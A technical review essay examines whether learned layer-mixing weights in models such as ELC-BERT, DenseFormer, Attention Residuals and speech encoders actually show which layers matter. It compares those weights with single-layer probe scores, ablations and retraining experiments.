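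Unconstrained weights can be negative, which allows subtraction but makes it misleading to rank the layers from highest to lowest weight. A weight of −0.5 changes the sum as much as a weight of 0.5 does, but it would rank at the bottom.

### Different tokens and different content

If half the tokens would do best with a weight of 0.9 on the embedding and the other half with 0.1, the scalar mix may learn a shared weight of 0.5, which suits neither group. Letting the weights vary by token removes this restriction, but averaging them afterwards hides the differences between tokens again. An average of 0.05 could mean that every token has a weight of 0.05 on the embedding, or that one token in twenty has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0.

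A weight also measures only how much of a layer's vector enters the sum, so it doesn't show which information in that vector the probe uses. Weight on the embedding layer doesn't necessarily mean that the probe uses surface content, because embeddings alone are enough to tag most words correctly. Weight on a deep layer doesn't necessarily mean that the probe uses syntax either, because a probe can still read token identity from BERT's last layer. Determining which content matters requires a removal test such as amnesic probing.

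### Weights against single-layer scores

*Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) compares the layer weights with how well each layer performs alone. Across ten combinations of task and model, using versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the mean rank correlation between the two was 0.66.

Pasad and colleagues used a measure that tracked performance better than the mixing weights did, even though the weights were trained on the tasks and the measure was not designed for them. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds linear projections of two sets of vectors that correlate as strongly as possible, to measure how closely each layer's vectors relate to the identity of the spoken word. This measure had a mean correlation of 0.90 with performance.

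*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* repeated the comparison after normalising every layer, so differences in scale cannot explain the results. It used the large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT and tested every other layer separately.

| Task | Rank correlation of weights with single-layer performance |
|---|---|
| Speech enhancement (removing noise) | 0.711 |
| Speaker identification | 0.494 |
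| Phoneme recognition | 0.393 |
| Emotion recognition | 0.371 |
| Voice conversion | −0.693 |

For speaker identification, the best layer did not receive the largest weight in either model. The weights also changed sharply between neighbouring layers, while performance changed smoothly. The paper recommends testing layers separately. *VARAN* (2025) later summarised this line of work as showing that weights and performance are not correlated, which overstates the results. The correlation is positive in four of the five tasks, though mostly weak.

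In voice conversion, where a system repeats one person's words in another person's voice, higher weights tended to go to worse layers, probably because the input speakers differ between training and testing. The system trains only on recordings of the target speaker, so information about the speaker's voice does no harm and may even help. In testing, the recordings come from other people, and the same information lets their voices leak into the output. The weights can therefore favour layers that make the system's output worse when it converts other people's speech.

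Detecting fake audio raises the same problem. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) argues that weights learned on one kind of data do not show which layers work on another. It cites an experiment on recordings from outside the training data, in which the best single layer of the speech model XLS-R had an error rate of 5.6%, compared with 9.8% for a method that pooled all the layers.

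A single-layer score isn't a perfect standard either. In Pasad and colleagues' experiments, two of the top layers of the large wav2vec 2.0 failed to train on speech recognition at all, although the researchers found a fair amount of phonetic information there using another measure. And some layers are useful only in combination. Suppose the correct answer is $a$, either 1 or −1, and $n$ is random noise about ten times as large. Layer 1 holds $a + n$ and layer 2 holds $-n$. Equal weights cancel the noise and leave $0.5a$, so layer 2's large weight is justified even though layer 2 alone contains no information about $a$ and its single-layer score is no better than chance.

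The weighted sum can also be useful when its weights are a poor guide to the layers' importance. For the base version of wav2vec 2.0, using a learned weighted sum of the layers instead of the last layer alone cut the phoneme error rate from 28.37% to 5.74%.

### Removal, retraining and direct effect

Much of the disagreement arises because "important" can mean several things. Each measure below corresponds to a different question about a layer.

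| Measure | Question | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight | How strongly does the trained sum multiply this layer? | Length, redundancy and overlap |
| Single-layer score | How well can a probe do with this layer alone? | Some layers help only in combination |
| Direct effect on the output | How far does this layer's own output move the prediction? | Ignores effects through later layers |
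| Loss after removal | How much does the finished model depend on this layer? | Later layers may compensate, or the change of scale may do the damage |
| Loss after retraining without the connection | Can a model learn to do without it? | The new model may work differently from the old one |

These measures can give very different results when two layers are identical and each has a weight of 0.5. Both layers have the same single-layer score. Setting one weight to zero halves the sum, which may cause errors in a probe trained on the full-length sum. Doubling the other weight restores the original sum, and a probe retrained without the first layer would perform just as well.

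In a whole language model, later layers can themselves compensate for a removed layer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measured each layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model both by removing the layer's output and by applying the unembedding to that output to see how far it directly favours the model's answer. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. For most prompts and layers, the effect of removal was smaller than the direct effect, although removal should also capture indirect effects. The paper attributes the difference to later layers, which change their own outputs to counteract the removal. A small loss after removal therefore doesn't prove that the layer contributed little.

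The amount of information in a component doesn't predict the damage from removing it either. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that mutual information was generally a poor predictor of this damage for single units in image networks, though such units are much smaller than transformer layers.

When the layer weights are part of the model itself, removing a connection tests whether the trained model uses it. Testing whether a model with the same architecture could perform as well without that connection requires retraining. DenseFormer is a causal model that learns its own layer weights, and removing its small weights tests whether the trained model uses those connections.

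### When the weights are good evidence

A mixing weight is still informative if changing it makes the result worse. An easy way to check is to replace the learned weights with a plain average, and Toshniwal and colleagues found that the resulting drop in performance differed by model. On coreference, XLNet-large lost only 0.1 points on average over the six pooling methods, while SpanBERT-large, a relative of BERT that also learns to predict whole phrases, lost about 1 point. SpanBERT's pattern is therefore less likely to be an arbitrary choice among equally good ones, though its weights still need a correction for length.

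Independent measurements sometimes support the weights too. *Boosting Self-Supervised Embeddings for Speech Enhancement* (2022) measured how far apart each layer places clean and noisy speech. In three models, this distance correlated with the weights learned for removing noise at 0.85 or higher. The paper left out the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0, which earlier work had found peculiar, so the agreement holds only without them. Noise removal also had the highest correlation in the comparison with normalised layers.

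*Investigating self-supervised learning for speech enhancement and separation* (2022) found that layer weights agreed more clearly with single-layer performance on separating two speakers than on removing noise. The lower layers generally got higher weights. On separation, the deeper layers of HuBERT Large did worse, and its first layer beat its last by 4.21 decibels. For removing noise, however, its best single layer was the twelfth.

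The strongest case that a large weight marks an important layer combines normalised layers, weights that agree across seeds and starting points, and a removal or retraining test that agrees with the weights. The removal test in *Shared Doubt* provides part of this evidence. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* discusses several deepfake studies, one of which also provides part of it. In that study, layers 4 to 7 of the large models got the highest weights, and keeping only the first 10 to 12 layers worked as well as the full model or better. This suggests that the upper layers, which had low weights, are less important, but it doesn't establish that layers 4 to 7 matter more than the layers just below them.

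## A masked language model that learns its own layer weights: ELC-BERT

ELC-BERT ("Every Layer Counts" BERT), Charpentier and Samuel's masked language model, learns in-model mixing weights during pretraining. In one version, the last layer gives the embedding a large weight, which prompted the suggestion that this layer recovers lost surface information.

Charpentier and Samuel built ELC-BERT for the 2023 BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words of English. ELC-BERT won both tracks. The 100-million-word model has 12 layers and 98 million parameters. Apart from the layer weights, it follows LTG-BERT, a design for small training sets that Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues described in *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023). LTG-BERT is therefore the comparison model without layer weights.

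### How the weighting works

Let $v_0$ be the embedding, $v_i$ the output of layer $i$, and $x_n$ the input to layer $n$. In a standard transformer, leaving out normalisation,

$$x_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} v_i, \qquad v_n = \text{att}(x_n) + \text{mlp}(x_n + \text{att}(x_n)).$$

ELC-BERT changes both equations:

$$x_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \alpha_{i,n} v_i, \qquad v_n = \text{att}(x_n) + \text{mlp}(\text{att}(x_n)).$$

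Each layer has its own softmax weights $\alpha_{i,n}$. Layer 1 has only the embedding as input, so its single weight is 1, while layer 12 divides its weight among twelve vectors. The model has 78 of these weights in total, and they are the same for every token in every sentence.

At the start of training, the raw number behind each weight is 1 for the previous layer and 0 for all the others. At layer 3, the softmax turns these into weights of 0.58 for layer 2 and 0.21 each for layer 1 and the embedding. The initial preference for the previous layer is mild in the deep layers. At layer 12, for example, layer 11 starts with a weight of 0.20 and every other vector with 0.07.

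The other change removes $x_n$ from the input to the feed-forward step, so that step now receives only the output of attention. In the code for the 100-million-word model on Hugging Face, the prediction head reads only $v_{12}$, and everything in $v_{12}$ has passed through attention. The embedding of "barks" can therefore affect the prediction at its own position only if some attention head attends from "barks" to itself, or to another position that already carries information about it. A standard transformer carries the embedding to the prediction head by addition.

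Charpentier and Samuel also trained three variants. The zero-start variant starts all the raw numbers at 0, so each layer begins with an equal mix, and it puts $x_n$ back into the feed-forward input. The normalised variant does the same and also scales every $v_i$ to length 1. The weighted-output variant gives the prediction head a learned mix of the embedding and all twelve layer outputs.

### Results with and without layer weights

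The table gives the scores after training on 100 million words. BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences that differ slightly, only one of which is grammatical, and the score is how often the model gives the grammatical one the higher probability. A supplement adds tests such as matching answers to questions. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. Researchers fine-tune the model (train it further) on each task.

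| Model | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | GLUE | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTG-BERT (no layer weights) | 85.8 | 76.8 | 77.9 | −0.42 |
| ELC-BERT, as submitted | 85.3 | 76.6 | 78.3 | −0.26 |
| Zero start | 84.9 | 78.5 | 79.4 | −0.38 |
| Normalised outputs | 85.1 | 76.0 | 78.2 | −0.13 |
| Weighted output | 86.1 | 76.0 | 78.2 | −0.28 |

On BLiMP, the submitted model scores half a point below LTG-BERT. It does better on island effects, the limits on which part of a sentence a question can be about (83.9 against 79.8), and worse on making reflexives such as "herself" agree with the noun they refer to (92.8 against 96.1). Its lead of 0.4 points on GLUE is small compared with the standard deviation of 3.2, and Charpentier and Samuel say that chance could explain it. Most of the variation comes from one task. Without it, the scores are 80.5 and 79.5, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.1. Only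 the zero-start variant clearly beats LTG-BERT on GLUE.

### What MSGS measures

The submitted model's largest advantage is on MSGS, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, which tests whether a model follows a grammatical rule or a surface rule when both fit the training examples. Suppose that sentences in the fine-tuning data contain the word "the" exactly when their main verb ends in "-ing". A classifier can label all of these sentences correctly by checking either feature, but each test sentence has only one of the two.

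The score is the Matthews correlation between the classifier's answers and the grammatical rule. It is 1 if the classifier always follows the grammatical rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule. If both labels are equally common in the test and in the answers, a score of −0.26 means the classifier follows the grammatical rule on 37% of the sentences, and −0.42 means 29%. On average, both models therefore rely more on the surface rule than on the grammatical rule.

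The average covers six pairings of a grammatical feature with a surface feature. A control construction is a sentence like "John promised Mary to leave."

| Grammatical feature | Surface feature | LTG-BERT | ELC-BERT | Normalised variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | −0.72 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Main verb in "-ing" | "the" comes before "a" | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Control construction | Contains "the" | −0.42 | −0.64 | −0.32 |
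| Control construction | "the" comes before "a" | −0.86 | −0.81 | −0.32 |
| Contains an adjective | Contains "the" | −0.20 | 0.01 | −0.27 |
| Contains an adjective | "the" comes before "a" | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.48 |

About three quarters of the submitted model's gain comes from the first row, where its standard deviation is 0.88 on a scale from −1 to 1. Without that row, the averages are −0.31 for ELC-BERT and −0.36 for LTG-BERT. The normalised variant has a broader lead, averaging −0.15 without that row.

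Charpentier and Samuel report that the submitted model's gain is statistically significant, but their repeated runs start from the same pretrained model and vary the random seed and learning rate of the fine-tuning. The test therefore compares two particular networks, and a second pretraining run of each design might give a different gap. The gain also did not appear in training on 10 million words, where a small zero-start ELC-BERT scored −0.45 and a small LTG-BERT scored −0.43.

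A higher MSGS score does not mean that a model has less surface information. The benchmark includes control tasks in which only one feature predicts the label. When that feature was whether "the" comes before "a", LTG-BERT scored 0.50, ELC-BERT 0.77 and the normalised variant 0.99. The models with layer weights learned this surface rule more easily than LTG-BERT, even though they followed surface rules less often when a grammatical rule was also available. MSGS tests the whole fine-tuned model, so its scores can't be used to identify which layers supplied either kind of information.

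### Reading the weight matrix

Charpentier and Samuel interpret only the weights of the normalised variant. In the other variants, the layer outputs differ in length, which makes the weights hard to compare, as Fayyaz and colleagues found with XLNet. Charpentier and Samuel show the weights in a heatmap, rescaled so that an equal share always appears as 1, the same as the fixed weight in a standard transformer.

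| Layer | Where the weight goes | Charpentier and Samuel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | More weight on the embedding | These layers work on surface information |
| 6–10 | Mainly the previous three layers and layers 4 and 5; almost none on layers 0–3 | These layers work on more linguistic features and get transformed embedding information through layers 4 and 5 |
| 11 | Similar, with more on layer 4 | The layer may be getting surface knowledge from layer 4 |
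| 12 | Similar to layer 11, but the embedding has the third-largest weight | "Most likely" to recover surface information lost on the way, for the prediction head |

These weights are better evidence than most probe weights. All the vectors have the same length, and the weights start out equal, so training must have produced the pattern. The $v_i$ are also separate layer outputs, so they avoid the overlap between hidden states. But if layer 4 copies the embedding into its output, a weight on layer 4 is partly a weight on the embedding.

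The weights do not fully support the interpretation in the right-hand column. Charpentier and Samuel did not probe the layers for surface or syntactic content, or remove any connection to measure the effect. The idea that layers 1 to 5 work on surface information is based on the weight they give the embedding, but an embedding also contains much of the information a probe needs to label parts of speech and dependencies. Some of this weight is also unavoidable, because layer 1 has no other input and layer 2 has only one other.

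The normalised variant also isn't the model that won the 100-million-word track. The two differ in their starting weights, feed-forward input and vector length, and the normalised variant scores noticeably higher on MSGS. Its learned weights may therefore differ from those of the winning model.

In *BabyLMs for isiXhosa*, Matzopoulos, Hendriks and colleagues (2025) trained ELC-BERT on 13 million words of isiXhosa, a South African language, and interpreted the weight on the embedding in nearly the opposite way. Early in training, the layers put most of their weight on the embedding and the immediately preceding layers. The embedding's weight then fell but stayed higher than in the English model. Matzopoulos and colleagues suggest that this emphasis explains the model's gains in part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition, because embeddings encode words' syntactic roles. Charpentier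 and Samuel treat the embedding as a source of surface information instead, and the weight alone doesn't show which interpretation is right.

The gains are weak support for either view. ELC-BERT scored 87.7 on tagging and 88.6 on entities, against 87.0 and 85.4 for RoBERTa, a standard relative of BERT. But RoBERTa also lacks LTG-BERT's other changes, so the layer weights may not be responsible. Another BabyLM model without the layer weights, which learns to predict broad semantic categories for masked words, also beat RoBERTa on both tasks. Matzopoulos and colleagues also trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) instead of the 2,000 used for the small English model, so their embedding weight may have been higher only because it had less time to fall.

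### What layer 12 could recover

The idea that layer 12 recovers a token's surface information has a problem at masked positions, where the model makes most of its predictions. ELC-BERT uses LTG-BERT's training objective, for which Samuel and colleagues describe the same masking scheme that Voita and colleagues used. Only the predictions at selected positions count toward the loss. With 15% of the positions selected, a text of 1,000 tokens gives 150 predictions:

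| Input at the selected position | Number of predictions | What the embedding holds there |
|---|---|---|
| Mask symbol | 120 | The same vector every time |
| Random token | 15 | The wrong token |
| Original token | 15 | The right answer |

At the 120 masked positions, the embedding contains no information about the missing word. It doesn't contain the word's position either, because LTG-BERT supplies position separately to attention. Layer 12 can get only one piece of information from the embedding there, which is that the position is masked. This could be useful, since the layer should handle a masked position differently from a visible word, but it isn't surface information that earlier layers have lost.

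Recovery in Charpentier and Samuel's sense can work at the 15 unchanged positions, where the embedding identifies the correct token. The model still has to infer from context whether the visible token is the original, because random tokens are just as common at selected positions. Copying the visible token would be right only about half the time.

The embeddings of other words may be more useful. Attention in layer 12 takes $x_{12}$ at every position as input, and the weight on the embedding is the same at every position. If the mask symbol replaces "barks" in "The dog barks loudly", layer 12 can attend to "dog" and "loudly", and a larger weight on the embedding makes them easier to identify. This is also surface information, but about the neighbouring words, and it can help with the 120 predictions for which the position's own embedding is no use.

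When the tokenizer has split a word into pieces and only one piece is masked, the visible pieces often nearly determine the missing one. Samuel and colleagues note that a model can often fill it in without any distant context, so a last layer with exact access to the neighbouring pieces has an advantage. They also tested masking whole words and longer spans, which makes this shortcut less available.

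At the remaining 850 positions in the example, the outputs of layer 12 don't affect the loss, because the model isn't scored there and no later layer uses them. Preserving the identity of those tokens at their own positions therefore can't have led training to increase the embedding's weight. Their embeddings could have contributed to the increase only by helping with predictions at other positions.

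Token identity can become easier to read again in the top layers without learned layer weights, as it did in Voita and colleagues' masked model. Where a random token had replaced the original, that model's upper layers recovered the original. A layer 12 that mainly copied its input embedding would recover the random token instead. The same test on ELC-BERT would show which token its last layer recovers, but Charpentier and Samuel did not run it.

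Researchers could also separate the explanations by setting layer 12's weight on the embedding to zero, rescaling the other weights, and measuring the loss at each kind of selected position. If the loss rises mostly where the token is unchanged, layer 12 was reusing that token's embedding. If it rises mostly at masked positions, the layer was using either the neighbours' embeddings or the sign that the position is masked. Removing the embedding only at the position being predicted, or only at the others, would distinguish the last two possibilities.

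The answer could differ between the two versions of the model. In the normalised variant, but not in the submitted model, the feed-forward step receives $x_{12}$ directly, so a position's own embedding can influence the output without passing through attention.

### Retraining under other conditions

Charpentier and Samuel trained their 100-million-word model for more than 450 epochs, far longer than most entrants did. In *Bigger is not always better*, the challenge's organisers (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained ELC-BERT and LTG-BERT on the same 100 million words for only 20 epochs each, to test how much of ELC-BERT's success came from the extra training. The paper's MSGS figures use the challenge's summary score, on which the original ELC-BERT scores 0.47 instead of −0.26.

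| | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | GLUE | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, original | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| LTG-BERT, original | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| ELC-BERT, 20 epochs | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| LTG-BERT, 20 epochs | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.19 |

Wilcox and colleagues conclude that the layer connections add little to LTG-BERT. Their comparison is the most direct, because both models had the same data and the same number of epochs. It doesn't show whether the weights would become useful with longer training. The gap on MSGS was 0.19 after the long training and 0.06 after the short one, but MSGS scores vary so much between fine-tuning runs that this is weak evidence.

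Loáiciga, Fysikoudi and Sayeed (2025), in *Exploring smaller batch sizes for a high-performing BabyLM model architecture*, retrained the 10-million-word ELC-BERT with less computing power. They conclude that its advantage mostly disappears without long training. The retrained models scored between 44 and 52 on BLiMP, compared with 80 for the original. Guessing gives 50, so the retrained models had learned almost nothing that BLiMP measures.

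Training time is unlikely to be the main reason. One run combined 16 batches of 506 examples before each update, which gives the original batch size of 8,096. It ran for the original 31,250 steps, or 1,736 epochs, and still scored only 49. Loáiciga and colleagues mention that the original team's hardware was different and combines batches differently. They did not adjust the learning rate for their own smaller batches or train LTG-BERT under the same conditions. Their results therefore show that ELC-BERT is hard to reproduce, but don't separate the effect of the layer weights from that of the training set-up.

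Their MSGS scores rose from 29 to between 39 and 47, while their BLiMP scores fell to chance. Several runs with different settings also had the same MSGS score, which could happen if the fine-tuned classifiers gave every sentence the same label. A higher MSGS score is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned more grammar.

*ELC-ParserBERT* (2024) adds a parser network to ELC-BERT, so it is mainly a test of the parser and not of the layer weights.

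Charpentier and Samuel (2024) were more cautious about the weights in *GPT or BERT*, their follow-up to ELC-BERT. Their new model, GPT-BERT, is trained on both masked and causal prediction. It treats the attention and feed-forward steps as separate layers with their own weights, so a 12-layer model has 24 steps and 300 weights. The weights can be any real numbers, including negative ones, as in the causal model DenseFormer.

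Retraining the 10-million-word version without the layer weights raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10.8 to 11.2 and lowered its BLiMP score by 1.3 points. But it improved the scores on MNLI, the largest GLUE task, by 0.2 points and on EWOK, a test of concepts such as spatial relations, by 0.6. Charpentier and Samuel call the value of the weights "not clear", especially as they make training almost 1.5 times slower.

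GPT-BERT's weights don't easily show what ELC-BERT's last layer does with the embedding. Each step outputs its input plus what it adds, so the terms in the weighted sum overlap. In the published pseudocode, the embedding has no separate weight and enters the sum only as part of the steps' outputs. A model could therefore keep or cancel much of the embedding without this showing in any single weight.

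## Causal language models that learn their own layer weights: DenseFormer and Attention Residuals

If ELC-BERT's last layer reuses the embedding to help restore tokens, we might expect causal models to do the opposite, since they predict the next token instead. DenseFormer and Attention Residuals are two causal designs in which every layer learns how much of the embedding to use. In both, layers far above the bottom of the network still give the embedding noticeable weight, but in DenseFormer that weight turns negative in the later layers.

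### A weighted average after every layer

Pagliardini, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *DenseFormer*, add one operation after each layer of a standard transformer. Let $X_0$ be the embedding, $X_i$ the hidden state that layer $i$ produces, and $Y_i$ the mixture that the next layer receives in its place. With $Y_0 = X_0$,

$$X_i = Y_{i-1} + f_i(Y_{i-1}), \qquad Y_i = \sum_{j=0}^{i} \alpha_{i,j} X_j.$$

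The last mixture goes to the prediction head. The weights can be negative and don't have to sum to 1, because there is no softmax, though Pagliardini and colleagues call this a weighted average. They are the same for every token. In a 48-layer model, 1,224 of the 378 million parameters are these weights. Training starts with $\alpha_{i,i} = 1$ and every other weight at 0, so the model starts as an ordinary transformer.

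After training on about 4 billion tokens of web text, the 48-layer DenseFormer had a perplexity of 17.84, against 18.61 for a standard transformer of the same depth. The standard design needed 72 layers to do as well (17.82). DenseFormer can also rescale the previous layer's contribution. To test whether this rescaling explained the improvement, Pagliardini and colleagues trained a transformer with a learned scale on each residual connection and no access to distant layers. Its perplexity was 18.45, so most of the gain comes from the added connections.

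### Positive early, negative late

The learned weights form a pattern that hardly changes between random seeds or between models with 48 and 72 layers. Each mixture gives large weights to the current layer and the few before it. The embedding also gets large weights, positive in the earlier layers and negative in the later ones. Near the top, the layers in one group give large weights to all the earlier layers in that group. The pattern is mostly in place after 5,000 of the 40,000 training steps.

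This makes the weights more trustworthy than probe weights that vary from seed to seed, although all the runs started from the same layer weights.

The negative weights don't mean that the model subtracts the embedding overall, because the hidden states in the sum also contain it. The cosine similarity between each mixture $Y_i$ and the token's embedding is a better measure because it takes the whole sum into account. In DenseFormer, this similarity is high in the earlier layers and drops considerably in the later ones. In a standard transformer, it falls very early and stays low.

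Pagliardini and colleagues hypothesise that the model uses the current token in its earlier layers, then removes the token's influence to predict the next one. Removal would help because their published code uses the same table for embedding and unembedding. Any of the embedding of "barks" that remains in the last mixture therefore raises the score of "barks" as the next token, and a word rarely follows itself.

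The cosine curve fits this hypothesis but could have other causes. Similarity to the embedding also falls when later layers add long vectors in other directions, and the standard transformer reaches a low similarity without any negative weights. A low cosine also does not mean that the token's identity is gone, since a linear map could still recover it from BERT's top layers. In other causal models, token identity does become steadily harder for probes to recover with depth, but Pagliardini and colleagues did not train such a probe on DenseFormer.

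### Training with fewer connections

Most of DenseFormer's weights are small, but perplexity rose sharply when Pagliardini and colleagues set more than about 15% of them to zero, starting with the smallest. A small weight can still matter if it multiplies a vector with a large norm, and the layers above have adapted to the exact mixture they receive.

Models trained from the start with fewer connections did much better. In some of them, each mixture included only hidden states at a fixed spacing, counted back from the current layer. This spacing also determines which mixtures give the embedding a direct weight.

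| 48-layer model | Perplexity | Mixtures that include the embedding directly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 18.61 | none |
| One mixture of all layers, at the end | 18.33 | after layer 48 |
| Last four layers and the embedding | 18.28 | all |
| Every twelfth hidden state | 17.96 | after layers 12, 24, 36 and 48 |
| Every fourth hidden state, with a mixture after every fifth layer | 17.87 | after layers 20 and 40 |
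| Full DenseFormer | 17.84 | all |

The model with a perplexity of 17.87 has only 5% of the full set of connections and includes the embedding in just two mixtures. It clearly outperforms the model in which every mixture includes the embedding but otherwise only the last four layers. Direct access to the embedding therefore can't explain most of DenseFormer's advantage, which depends more on access to distant layers. None of these runs removed the embedding alone, so they don't show how much the weights on the embedding contribute.

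The weights also work better when they are trained with the layers from the start. When Pagliardini and colleagues held them at their starting values for the first 10,000 steps, the sparse model's perplexity was 18.23 instead of 17.87. They suggest that the network settles early into a solution that doesn't use the extra connections, though a different learning-rate schedule might help. DenseFormer's pattern is therefore evidence about a network trained with these connections from the start, and an ordinary transformer may distribute its computation across layers differently.

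### Attention over depth

*Attention Residuals*, which the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in March 2026, lets the weights change from token to token. It treats each attention step and each feed-forward step as a layer of its own. Let $v_0$ be the embedding and $v_i$ the output of step $i$. The input to step $l$ is

$$x_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i,l} v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i,l} = \frac{\exp\left(w_l \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_i)\right)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} \exp\left(w_l \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_j)\right)}.$$

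Each step has its own query vector $w_l$, which is learned in training and is the same for every token. RMSNorm rescales each source vector to a standard size to form its key, and the dot product of the query and the key is the source's raw score. All queries start at zero, so every source begins with equal weight.

The weights vary between tokens because the keys do. For example, if a step has three sources, starting with the embedding, the raw scores for "the" might be 0, 0 and 1, which give weights of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The scores for "barks" might be 1, 0 and 1, which give weights of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The embedding's raw score at a given step depends only on the token, so it is the same wherever "barks" occurs. Its weight can still change with context because the other sources' scores do.

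Attention Residuals normalises only the keys, so a source vector's length doesn't affect its score. The length does affect the source's contribution, because the sum uses the original vectors. The Kimi Team's heatmaps show the weights without correcting for length.

In those heatmaps, which average over tokens in a 16-layer model, each step gives the most weight to the output just before it. The embedding keeps noticeable weight through all the layers, especially before attention steps, while feed-forward steps rely more narrowly on recent outputs. The Kimi Team connects this difference to the fact that attention moves information between positions, while feed-forward steps work within each position. That explanation is plausible, since a later position that attends to "barks" may need information about which word it was.

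### What the ablations isolate

To save memory, the Kimi Team also built a version called Block AttnRes, which adds up the outputs within a group of consecutive steps and gives each group one weight. The embedding is always a separate source. The ablations below report the loss (lower is better) of a model with 16 layers, or 32 steps, and 436 million active parameters.

| Design | Validation loss |
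|---|---|
| DenseFormer | 1.767 |
| Standard transformer | 1.766 |
| Last eight outputs and the embedding | 1.764 |
| All 32 steps in one group | 1.757 |
| Fixed scalar weights | 1.749 |
| Groups of four steps | 1.746 |
| Full version without normalised keys | 1.743 |
| Full Attention Residuals | 1.737 |
| Full version with a query computed from the current hidden state | 1.731 |

The version with all steps in one group comes closest to testing the embedding by itself. Each step after the first mixes only two vectors, the embedding and the sum of all outputs so far. In a standard transformer the balance between these two is fixed, and letting the model set it for each token lowers the loss by 0.009, almost a third of the full gain. The improvement could come from using more of the embedding, less of it, or different amounts at different depths, and the loss doesn't show which.

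The model limited to the embedding and the last eight outputs performed almost no better than the standard transformer. This limit is stricter than the similar one in DenseFormer, where the last four hidden states carry older content forward, because the model cannot directly use any other output from more than eight steps back. Like DenseFormer's ablations, the result suggests that access to distant intermediate layers matters more than access to the embedding and recent layers.

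Another variant split each vector into 16 slices and gave each slice its own mixture of layers. This raised the grouped version's loss from 1.746 to 1.752. The Kimi Team infers that when a layer's output is relevant, it is relevant as a whole. This means that a weight on the embedding brings in all the information the embedding holds about the word, both surface and grammatical.

The design also works at a larger scale. The Kimi Team trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The version with grouped Attention Residuals beat the standard one on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 44.4, compared with 36.9 for the standard version. But the published heatmaps come from the 16-layer model, so they don't show whether the larger model weights the embedding the same way.

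### Why DenseFormer gained nothing in this comparison

The Kimi Team concludes from DenseFormer's loss of 1.767 that layer weights should depend on the input. This explanation is incomplete, because in the team's own ablation fixed scalar weights lowered the loss by 0.017, more than half of the full gain, and those weights don't depend on the input either.

Fixed weights also helped in *MUDDFormer* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2025), where adding DenseFormer's connections to a 24-layer model with 405 million parameters lowered its perplexity from 11.68 to 11.44. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss fell by about 0.021, compared with 0.042 in the original DenseFormer experiment. Letting the weights depend on the token lowered perplexity further, to 11.09. The Kimi Team is therefore probably right that input-dependent weights are better, but that alone doesn't explain why it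 found no benefit from fixed ones.

One possible reason is that the Kimi Team's formula for DenseFormer sums the separate outputs of the layers, whereas the original sums hidden states. With unrestricted weights, the two sums can express the same mixtures, but the same starting weights have different effects. A weight of 1 on the latest hidden state and 0 elsewhere gives an ordinary transformer, but the same weights on separate outputs would discard everything except the latest output. Xiao and colleagues found it critical for their own design to start as an ordinary transformer, so losing that starting point could erase the gain.

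The amount of training could matter too. The original DenseFormer experiment used about 4 billion tokens, the 405-million-parameter comparison in *MUDDFormer* used 7 billion, and the Kimi Team used 88 billion. DenseFormer's advantage shrank in that order, as it would if fixed weights mainly speed up early learning. But Xiao and colleagues still saw a clear benefit from DenseFormer in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the largest trained on 26 billion tokens. Depth is a less likely reason, because DenseFormer lowered the loss on a collection of books by about 0.027 at both 24 and 48 layers.

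### Does the embedding persist, or does the model subtract it?

The two weight patterns seem to conflict in the later layers, where the embedding keeps its weight in Attention Residuals but its weight becomes negative in DenseFormer. Much of this conflict comes from how the models are built.

| | DenseFormer | Attention Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sums | The embedding and whole hidden states | The embedding and separate step outputs |
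| Allowed weights | Any number | Positive, with a sum of 1 |
| Same weights for every token | Yes | No |
| Starting point | Ordinary transformer | Equal weights |

Attention Residuals, like ELC-BERT, can't subtract the embedding through its weights, because softmax weights can't be negative. It can still remove the embedding if a step's output contains the embedding's negative. In DenseFormer, the embedding can have a negative weight and still be present through the hidden states. Saying that the embedding "persists" in Attention Residuals and is "subtracted" in DenseFormer therefore describes only the direct weights, and the two networks could keep about the same amount of it.

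The heatmaps also cover different parts of the model. DenseFormer's include the mixture passed to the prediction head, while those in Attention Residuals cover the inputs to the attention and feed-forward steps, where the embedding may be useful even if it would be harmful in the final state.

A third design supports this distinction. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single hidden state with several parallel ones and lets the model learn how to mix them. Zhu and colleagues unrolled these mixtures in a model with about 1 billion parameters and four parallel states, trained on 500 billion tokens. This gave the coefficient of each earlier layer's separate output in each later input, which avoids the overlap between hidden states. The embedding contributed to the inputs of most layers but not to the final state used for prediction. Zhu and colleagues explain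 that a leftover embedding usually harms next-token prediction, especially when the embedding and unembedding share a table, as they do in this model.

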